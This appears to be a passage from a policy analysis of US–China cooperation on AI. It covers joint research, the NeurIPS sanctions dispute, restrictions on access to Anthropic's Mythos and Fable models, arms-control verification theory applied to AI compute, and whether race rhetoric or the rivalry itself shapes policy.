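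This comparison leaves out how much each kind of cooperation would achieve, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. Protocols are safe to share because they reveal little, so the partners also learn little from them. Still, even a modest protocol could be useful now. Thurnherr put definitions of an AI incident in the category to share by default, and Washington and Beijing have promised an incident channel but have not published a definition. The ratings are also judgments by 22 authors at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rank the risks differently. The ratings don't rule out cooperation in the two harder areas. For example, rivals could jointly test whether models produce false or biased content without revealing anything about their defenses.

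### Joint research in figures

American and Chinese scientists produced more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data cited in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). In AI safety research, Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

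The total is large partly because both countries publish so much. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the two countries worked together less than expected between 2000 and 2021, and that the gap widened over time. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China for *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

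*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less joint work between China and the United States, which it attributes to political tension. It also cites Stanford figures showing that joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. The pandemic had closed China's borders by then, so politics may not be the only cause. The period in which the two countries drifted apart also includes many years when few officials thought of AI as a security matter.

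More recent figures don't show a collapse in collaboration between American and Chinese labs. *WIRED* counted 141 joint papers out of 5,290 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, compared with 134 out of 4,497 in 2024 (Ben's Bites, *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*). The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions and only ten were at Chinese companies or universities. The count leaves out scientists who have yet to leave China. A professor at an American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find. American scientists also mentioned visa restrictions and the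 China Initiative, a program from Trump's first term that was meant to fight economic espionage and mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage.

### A sanctions list and a senator's panel

On March 23, 2026, the NeurIPS organizers published a handbook that said the conference would not review papers from sanctioned entities and linked to a US government database of them. The rule would have excluded Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and several Chinese AI companies, whatever their papers were about. The organizers withdrew it four days later. NeurIPS (2026) apologized, explained that the database covered far more than the law required the conference to exclude, and blamed the error on a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

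The dispute continued after the reversal. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that the association announced a boycott. It stopped funding scientists' attendance and, even after the apology, refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect".

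No official had called the conference a security risk. Its organizers went further than the law required because they misunderstood the sanctions, and scientists on both sides then avoided contact to protect themselves. Neither decision was based on the content of the research. Security framing can therefore reduce exchange without a new government order, although in this case the sanctions already existed and Chinese institutions prolonged the damage.

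That spring Senator Bernie Sanders brought together scientists from both countries in Washington. The reason given in his announcement, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, was that AI's own developers admit they may not be able to control it. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centers. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

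The panel was public, so its critics can hardly have feared a leak. They objected to the contact and to the call for joint rules. Sanders framed AI as a shared threat, while his critics framed it as a rivalry, and the dispute hurt him politically. The backlash did not stop official diplomacy, since Bessent announced plans for an AI protocol with China soon afterwards. A less prominent politician might still decide that such a panel isn't worth the trouble.

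### A network without China

The international network of safety institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has had a counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, since February 2025, but is not a member of the network.

Little of the network's published work has been sensitive. In its first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a Llama model, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, on public question sets that included school mathematics and reading comprehension. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that some of the questions were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the institutes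 wanted to learn how to test together. A second exercise checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, does not list the United States among the participants. The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents and had a cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

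The need to protect dangerous knowledge can't explain China's absence from the first two exercises. A Chinese institute could have run the first one alone, with the same model and questions. A better argument for a small group is that members who trust one another can move on to riskier material, as they did with cybersecurity. But members have been cautious even among themselves, and after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 they still listed what information to share as an open question (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

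At the same meeting, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first guide to best practice followed in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Friendly governments can evidently exchange technical knowledge without describing the work in terms of danger.

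The most sensitive tests take place in classified settings. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, tested Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal weapons information. The test questions would help any bomb maker who read them, so even governments on good terms would keep them secret. The safeguards developed from these tests are easier to share. Anthropic later described a filter it built with the agency to detect dangerous nuclear questions, and said it would share the approach with other developers.

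### Mythos: selected users, then no foreigners

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, saying the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software (Anthropic). About 50 partners got access to find and fix flaws in their own systems. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company limited access because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and because other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

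The restriction is a good example of secrecy that protects everyone. It bought time for repairs, and a repair to widely used software protects users in Beijing as well as in Boston. Anthropic's own forecast limits the argument, though. Withholding a model for a year helps only if companies make the repairs within that year, and Anthropic thought that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

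Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarizes a *New York Times* report that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos at an unofficial dialogue in Singapore. Anthropic refused, and the news alarmed the White House. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Chinese banks and hospitals have as much to fear from hackers as American ones, but a government that received Mythos could also use it for attacks. Fear of misuse and fear of a rival would each explain the refusal, so it isn't evidence of which mattered more. Anthropic could have offered to report flaws in Chinese software to its makers without handing over the model. Without an offer like that, Chinese institutes have little reason to share what they find, much as Indonesia withheld virus samples when it expected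 no vaccines in return.

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep that model and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic said it had reviewed the method and found that it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

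The order would have left American customers with access, even though the jailbreak, if it was dangerous, was dangerous in American hands too. The legal tool may explain this better than the motive does, because export-control law governs transfers to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes applying that law to people who merely use a model as unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not check its reasons. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists anxiety about China's access as one influence, along with uncertainty about what the technology can do and distrust of the companies and partners involved.

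Allies suffered much of the harm. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Read literally, the order also covered staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had just helped test Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) suggested that the ban could push foreign users towards Chinese models that they can download and run themselves, and that no American order could cut off.

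After two weeks, the government let some "trusted" American firms use Mythos again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the limits on both models on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), but foreign governments had seen how quickly Washington could cut them off. A week later, a member of parliament in Singapore, which had helped run the network's first joint test with the United States, asked how the country would secure access to frontier AI if the United States imposed more restrictions (MDDI, 2026).

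## Studies of verification: more demand for inspection, less willingness to be inspected

A government that can't count on access to another country's frontier AI has a reason to find out what that country is building and to guard its own laboratories more closely. Scholars of arms control have studied the conflict between these aims for weapons, and engineers and policy researchers have recently proposed ways to manage it for AI.

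### Enough to catch cheating, too much to be safe

Rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. Inspections could address the fear of cheating that is usually blamed for this, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections are themselves the obstacle, because an inspector who sees enough to be certain of compliance may also learn how to win a war against the inspected state.

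An agreement must therefore be transparent enough that a cheater would probably get caught, and secure enough that the inspecting state would not gain by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. If spies and satellites already catch most cheating, the two states can sign without inspectors. If not, and the least inspection that would reassure one side exceeds the most that the other can safely allow, no deal is possible. The model also implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying.

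Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The agency that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, who lived in the palaces the inspectors wanted to search, and Washington was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. Britain resisted inspection between the world wars because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Khrushchev likewise feared exposing Soviet weakness, which kept Moscow and Washington from agreeing on an inspection quota in 1963.

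### What alarm does to the room for agreement

To illustrate how alarm could matter, let the inspection level t be the chance of catching a violation in a given period. Suppose t must be at least 0.4 to reassure the inspecting state and at most 0.6 to be safe for the inspected one.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows where such limits could come from. Suppose a state that cheats has a 20 percent chance of finishing a weapon in each period. Compared with being caught and punished, finishing the weapon is worth 30 to the state and keeping the agreement is worth 10. The state loses that 10 if it finishes the weapon or gets caught, and the attempt lowers its payoff by 0.8.

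- The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 = 5.2.
- The expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8t) = 2 + 8t.
- Cheating does not pay if 2 + 8t ≥ 5.2, so t must be at least 0.4.

The upper limit on t depends on how much the inspecting state could gain in a conflict from what it learns. Suppose it would gain 20t, and that keeping the agreement is worth 12 more to it than a conflict in which it had learned nothing. It has no reason to exploit the inspections if 20t ≤ 12, so t can be at most 0.6.

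Now suppose both governments decide that the weapon would be decisive, which raises its value from 30 to 38 and the lower limit to 0.6. If each also comes to see the other as a likely attacker, the secrets that inspectors learn become more useful, say 30t instead of 20t, and the upper limit falls to 0.4.

| What officials believe | Least inspection that reassures | Most inspection that is safe | Room for agreement |
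|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| The weapon would be decisive | 0.6 | 0.6 | Only exactly 0.6 |
| Inspectors would help an attacker | 0.4 | 0.4 | Only exactly 0.4 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| The weapon might escape its maker's control | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

In the last row, fear of losing control cuts the value of the finished weapon from 30 to 26. Rivalry framing removes the room for agreement, while shared-threat framing widens it if officials believe the system endangers whoever builds it.

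In Coe and Vaynman's full model, the value of the finished weapon also affects the upper limit. The inspected state can expel the inspectors and arm openly. The better that option looks, the more the agreement must offer that state to stay in, and the less it can offer the inspecting state to keep its side of the deal. A belief that AI will be decisive therefore raises the lower limit on inspection and reduces the upper one.

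Fear of the race itself has the opposite effect. Suppose the weapon is worth 38, but the inspected state now considers a collapse of the agreement 4 worse than before. Measured against that collapse, the weapon is worth 42 and the agreement 14, so the lower limit drops from 0.6 to about 0.43. People who expect emergency framing to help cooperation are relying on this effect.

### The dead zone

The trade-off is harder for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals much more than the agreement covers when the technology is widely used.

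Civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell from military ones, since the same equipment enriches uranium for power stations and for bombs. But they are separate from most other military activity, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing their armies. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish in this way and closely tied to other military activity. These include cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only agreement they found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

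The talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Carter administration had sought a ban but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose information and "create an unacceptable risk". It thus refused, on security grounds, the inspections it thought an agreement would need.

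Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and a state that opened its code to inspectors might expose many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments limit behavior instead of capabilities, although governments could then respond only after the damage. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing promised in September 2026 follows this approach, since they would use it to report what AI has done, not what laboratories hold. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls.

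### Spotting a superintelligence project

Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI in general but not for superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need enormous new data centers, which satellites can see without anyone's permission and without revealing anything rivals don't already know. Most civilian AI work would look different from such a project, and no economy would yet depend on a superintelligence that hadn't been built. A state could protect military secrets by keeping its superintelligence training off the computers that run AI for its armed forces.

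Their optimism depends on the size of the project. In a footnote they concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well detection works as projects get smaller, measuring size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

Four of the eight proposals they compared ban training that uses more than a fixed number of calculations, from 10^24 in the strictest to 10^27 in the loosest. The table combines their account of what outsiders could see with a rough estimate of how long each cluster would take to reach those limits. The estimate assumes that each chip can do 10^15 calculations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed.

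| Chips | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary cooling units | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is hard to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

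Katzke and Futerman are therefore right about the loosest limits, which only a huge site could break within a year, but a site the size of a shipping container could break the strictest ones in that time. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better methods will lower the computing power a dangerous system needs, so limits would have to become stricter over time. One response is to limit research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such limits, but watching what scientists study is more intrusive than watching buildings, and the paper's ranking treats loss of privacy as a drawback.

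Existing chips are another problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a known owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each. Inspectors would have to search for existing chips only once, when an agreement began. After that they could follow new chips from the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them.

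The dual-use objection still applies after inspectors find a data center, because its chips could be training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. States could avoid the problem by banning all large clusters. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, and then they would have needed no inspectors to tell trucks from army transport. Civilians would have lost too much under that ban, and they would also lose a lot under a ban on large AI clusters. Separating military computers from the rest has also become harder since Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024, because the companies that inspectors would visit now supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

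### What each method would show and give away

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty that would let existing AI services continue while inspectors check that nobody is training a larger model. One method is to slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires fast traffic among thousands of chips, while answering users requires much less, so slower connections would make large training runs impractical without stopping the services.

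The table lists the main methods. Most of the judgments about readiness come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) that drew on 18 expert interviews. The estimate for counting chips comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

| Method | What it shows | What it could give away | How ready it is |
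|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether the declared chips are present | Where a country keeps its computing power, and how much it has | Under a year |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how much work the chips do | Patterns of activity | Needs new sensors and unsolved analysis |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip runs | Models, data and code if someone breaks the security | Unsolved problems, and some chips may need replacing |
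| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The same, if the tap is insecure | Could fit existing chips but needs development |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model as declared | The model and its data, unless both sides trust the computer used | Needs small trusted clusters |
| Interviews and on-site inspectors | Undeclared activity and inconsistent stories | Site layouts and staff whom spies might recruit | Precedents exist, but effectiveness is uncertain |
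| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that employees know of, even at hidden sites | Depends on who receives the reports | Could start soon, but effectiveness is uncertain |

Several of these methods work only in combination. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days of capacity a month. The developer declares training runs totaling 210,000 chip-days, and inspectors rerun a few random pieces to check that the results match. Power meters indicate that the chips were busy all month, so the developer has to explain the other 90,000 chip-days. On the assumptions above, those could have supplied about three times the strictest training limit. If the meters may be wrong by 10 percent, a run just over that limit could fit within the error. Baker and colleagues therefore confine their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months.

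The verification methods that are easiest to start, such as counting chips and protecting whistleblowers, reveal the least about what the computers are doing. A whistleblower program works better where employees can speak without fear, so it would probably reveal more about American laboratories than Chinese ones. The methods that show what the chips are running are the least ready to use and involve the most valuable secrets.

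### Whether privacy can widen the room

Engineers want inspectors to be able to confirm more without learning more. The best precedent comes from the talks on intermediate-range missiles. After the United States stopped demanding inspections anytime and anywhere, its negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

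Privacy-preserving methods for AI aim at the same result. A developer could give inspectors a fingerprint of its data, a short code computed from the data that doesn't reveal the contents. If inspectors later asked to rerun part of the work on a trusted machine, the developer could not secretly swap in different data, because the fingerprint would not match. Both sides still have to trust the device that takes the fingerprints, and each will suspect one that the other built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes a way to record everything entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust.

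In the numerical example, a method that halved what inspectors learn would cut the value of their knowledge from 30t to 15t. The upper limit would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the alarmed governments could agree on any level from 0.6 to 0.8. This is a strong argument for funding the research before a crisis, but Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until they are developed and tested much further. A flawed device would be worse than an ordinary inspection, because it could leak a complete model instead of a glimpse of a building.

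Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate as another remedy, but each side would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### Official demands and refusals

Some evidence suggests that alarm has increased official interest in verification, though mostly among advisers. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on how to check claims about a model's training, abilities and safety tests. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the brief, ties the need for such checks to fears of an AI arms race and says the checks must not undermine confidentiality. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the role of verification "foundational". But researchers and campaigners wrote all eight proposals that Koopmanschap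 and Barten compared.

Baker and colleagues describe a different response among legislators. Lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to retreat from strict AI safety proposals because they feared falling behind the other country, and that kind of fear leaves fewer rules to verify.

Chips are the clearest case of growing demand for inspection meeting refusal. In May 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require a way to confirm the location of exported advanced AI chips, mainly to prevent smuggling to China. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive. Still, the bill would have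 imposed checks only on foreign buyers, and it concerned the same kind of feature that treaty proposals rely on. Baker and colleagues see a possible bargain in which reliable checks on how buyers use chips would let Washington replace broad export bans with narrower ones.

Researchers disagree about whether better verification tools would make governments more willing to negotiate. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Katzke and Futerman likewise consider political will a bigger barrier than technology. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty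 caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

The 1987 missile treaty supports both sides of this argument. The new sensor made inspection less revealing, but Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger. Gorbachev's Politburo concluded that the generals opposed inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening it. Officials cannot begin a similar reassessment for AI until they know what a real inspection would expose. They could learn this from trial inspections of willing companies. Rival governments could also develop inspection tools together, since Bucknall and colleagues rate verification among the safer subjects for joint research.

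## Separating the effect of rhetoric from the US–China rivalry

Governments that distrust each other tend to describe each other in alarming language and to refuse inspections. This can make it look as if one caused the other, although distrust could have caused both. For AI, the obvious common cause, or confounder, is the rivalry between the United States and China.

### How a strong link can shrink

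The figures in this table are invented. They describe 100 imaginary negotiations over dangerous technologies. In half of them, leaders had talked publicly about a race with the other side.

| Rivalry between the parties | Negotiations with race talk | Failed | Negotiations without race talk | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Mild | 10 | 3 (30%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
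| All | 50 | 35 (70%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |

In this example, parties whose leaders talked about a race failed to agree 40 percentage points more often than other parties. But leaders talked about a race mostly where rivalry was already intense, and intense rivals usually failed to agree anyway. Among parties with the same level of rivalry, the gap is only 10 points.

Holding rivalry fixed can also hide part of the effect, because race talk may itself make a rivalry worse. Suppose it had turned ten of the 40 intense rivalries from mild to intense. Without the talk, those ten negotiations would have produced two failures instead of eight, the other 30 would have produced 21 instead of 24, and the ten between mild rivals would have produced two instead of three. The 50 negotiations would then have produced 25 failures instead of 35, so the talk would have raised the failure rate by 20 percentage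 points, twice the difference within each row.

Comparing cases statistically cannot separate the effect of rhetoric from that of the US–China rivalry, because AI has only one pair of leading powers. Reliably detecting the difference between a 70 and an 80 percent failure rate would take about 290 negotiations in each group, and there have been only about a dozen main diplomatic steps on AI since 2023. The remaining options are to check the order of events, look for changes in wording while the rivalry continued, compare allies with rivals, and trace how officials made particular decisions.

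### What came before the alarm of 2023

The US–China technology conflict is older than the public alarm about AI. In 2017, China published its plan to lead the world in AI. The same year, the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Congress then barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

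The largest step came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the American equipment for making them, wherever the seller was based. Officials said they aimed to deny China the chips behind its military modernization and surveillance, as Bradford, Li and Waxman recount in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*. ChatGPT appeared the next month, and the extinction statement followed in May 2023. The warnings of 2023 therefore can't have started the conflict over chips.

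But some officials had worried about AI earlier. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, traces them partly to researchers who wanted to limit access to computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. The essay argues that this general concern became a concern about China in 2021 and 2022. The careers of some people involved fit that account. Transformer names Jason Matheny among the officials behind the controls. He had studied risks to human survival at Oxford and worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which called in 2021 for tighter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment.

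The shared-threat framing of 2023 came too late to have caused the 2022 chip controls, but the rivalry framing could have helped to cause them, because companies and defense officials had been talking about a race since 2017.

### New words in the same rivalry

The US government has changed how it talks publicly about AI since 2023, while its rivalry with China has continued. If rhetoric had a large effect, US policy towards China should have changed along with it.

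| Period | Main public language in Washington | Chip exports to China | AI diplomacy with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Risks to manage | Controls tightened repeatedly | Geneva talks and Lima statement |
| 2025 | A race to win | Nvidia's H20 chip blocked in April, then allowed | United States refused the Paris statement, which China signed |
| 2026 | A race to win, with some talk of guardrails | Limits tightened in November | Incident channel promised |

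US chip policy hardly followed official rhetoric. The Biden administration tightened chip export controls for two years while speaking mostly of safety and risk. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, yet that summer it let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World attributes this reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

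The Trump administration's diplomacy matched its rhetoric more closely at first, when it turned away from safety declarations in 2025. The next year it agreed to an incident channel with China while still talking about winning. Race rhetoric evidently doesn't rule out modest cooperation when other conditions favor it. Whether it prevents binding limits is unclear from this record, because the two governments agreed to none with or without race rhetoric.

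Another weakness of the comparison is that the rhetoric changed along with the president. DeepSeek also released R1 on the day Trump took office, so any effect of the new rhetoric is hard to separate from the effects of a new administration and a stronger Chinese competitor. Biden's officials reportedly talked privately about beating China, and Chinese officials may have judged them by their chip controls rather than their speeches.

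### The same words among allies

If security language harms cooperation by itself, it should also do some harm between friendly governments. There is little sign that it has. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute kept testing American models, and the international network of institutes continued to publish joint work after its own name change.

Allies have suffered more from American policies aimed at China. The Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, as unwilling participants in the 2022 export controls. Both still objected to parts of the controls in 2025. In a smaller example, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wondered whether giving Washington early access to a model would stop a company from sharing it with allies that wanted to run their own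 safety tests.

Race talk has also spread to Europe without building much European trust in Washington. Phenomenal World argues that the European Union followed the American turn towards economic security, and quotes the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, calling for "economic de-risking" from China. Bradford and her colleagues write that the EU also wants "strategic autonomy", partly to avoid being harmed by the US–China rivalry.

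The evidence from allies suggests that calling AI a security issue does little harm to cooperation between governments that don't fear one another. It can't show that such language is harmless between rivals, because a British official who hears about an AI race knows that Britain is not the opponent. Allies may also cooperate on AI partly because they all worry about China, in which case rivalry helps explain why they cooperate as well as why other countries don't.

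### The order Trump put off

The best-documented decision that race talk may have affected is an American executive order on AI. In April 2026 Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the head of the Federal Reserve, called bank executives to an urgent meeting about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Officials then spent weeks drafting an order under which developers could voluntarily show the government their strongest models up to 90 days before release. The draft ruled out any licensing requirement.

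Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, a week after meeting Xi in Beijing. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, and that Sacks had indicated earlier in the week that he wouldn't oppose the plan. Researchers who use process tracing look for sequences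 like this one, in which someone made an argument about China, the president changed course within hours, and he then repeated the argument in public.

Other explanations fit the same events. A source told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) found the reason unclear and reported that several chief executives could not attend. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that the reviews could have slowed, and Semafor says industry found sympathy at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. Government departments were also fighting over who would run the tests. China may have been the easiest of several reasons to give publicly.

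Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days later, so the episode is only limited evidence of the race argument's influence. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change was that the government would get access for up to 30 days instead of 90, while some in industry had wanted 14. A former counsel to Vice President Vance, quoted in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), said that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but lost the war. If the race argument was decisive in May, its effect was to shorten the maximum access period by 60 days per model and delay the order by less than two weeks.

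The signed order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also uses rivalry framing to justify the reviews. Its stated aims include strengthening "both our national security and our global AI dominance". Officials therefore cited the lead over China first to delay the reviews and then to justify them. The order also has the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decide which models are covered, using a classified test. Critics of emergency framing predicted this kind of secrecy, though here it followed a demonstrated hacking ability as much as talk of a race.

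The order concerned American companies, so it is only indirect evidence about cooperation with China. Phenomenal World describes a case in which an American official's remark may have changed a Chinese decision. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark recalled the opium that Britain forced on China in the 19th century, and officials in Beijing soon told developers not to buy the chip. But Beijing already suspected the chip of having backdoors and wanted to promote Chinese ones, so the remark may only have hastened a decision it would have made anyway. The decision also concerned trade rather than AI safety.

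### The case that words follow power

According to the structural explanation, governments compete over AI because it gives them power, and they would do so even without the speeches describing that competition. Bradford and her colleagues note that most accounts explain the technology conflict this way. The United States wants to preserve its advantage, while China sees this as an attempt to contain it and responds by becoming more self-sufficient.

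AI's military uses support this reading more strongly now than in 2017. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that an American targeting cell of 20 people using the Maven system matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That gives militaries a reason to want the system even if nobody talks about a race. Späth considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, but not for other countries, which can get most of what they need without building the most advanced models.

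Talk of a race also tends to rise after a rival shows what it can do. Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 model to defend Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order. If rhetoric follows capabilities in this way, persuading politicians to soften it would do little to bring about an agreement.

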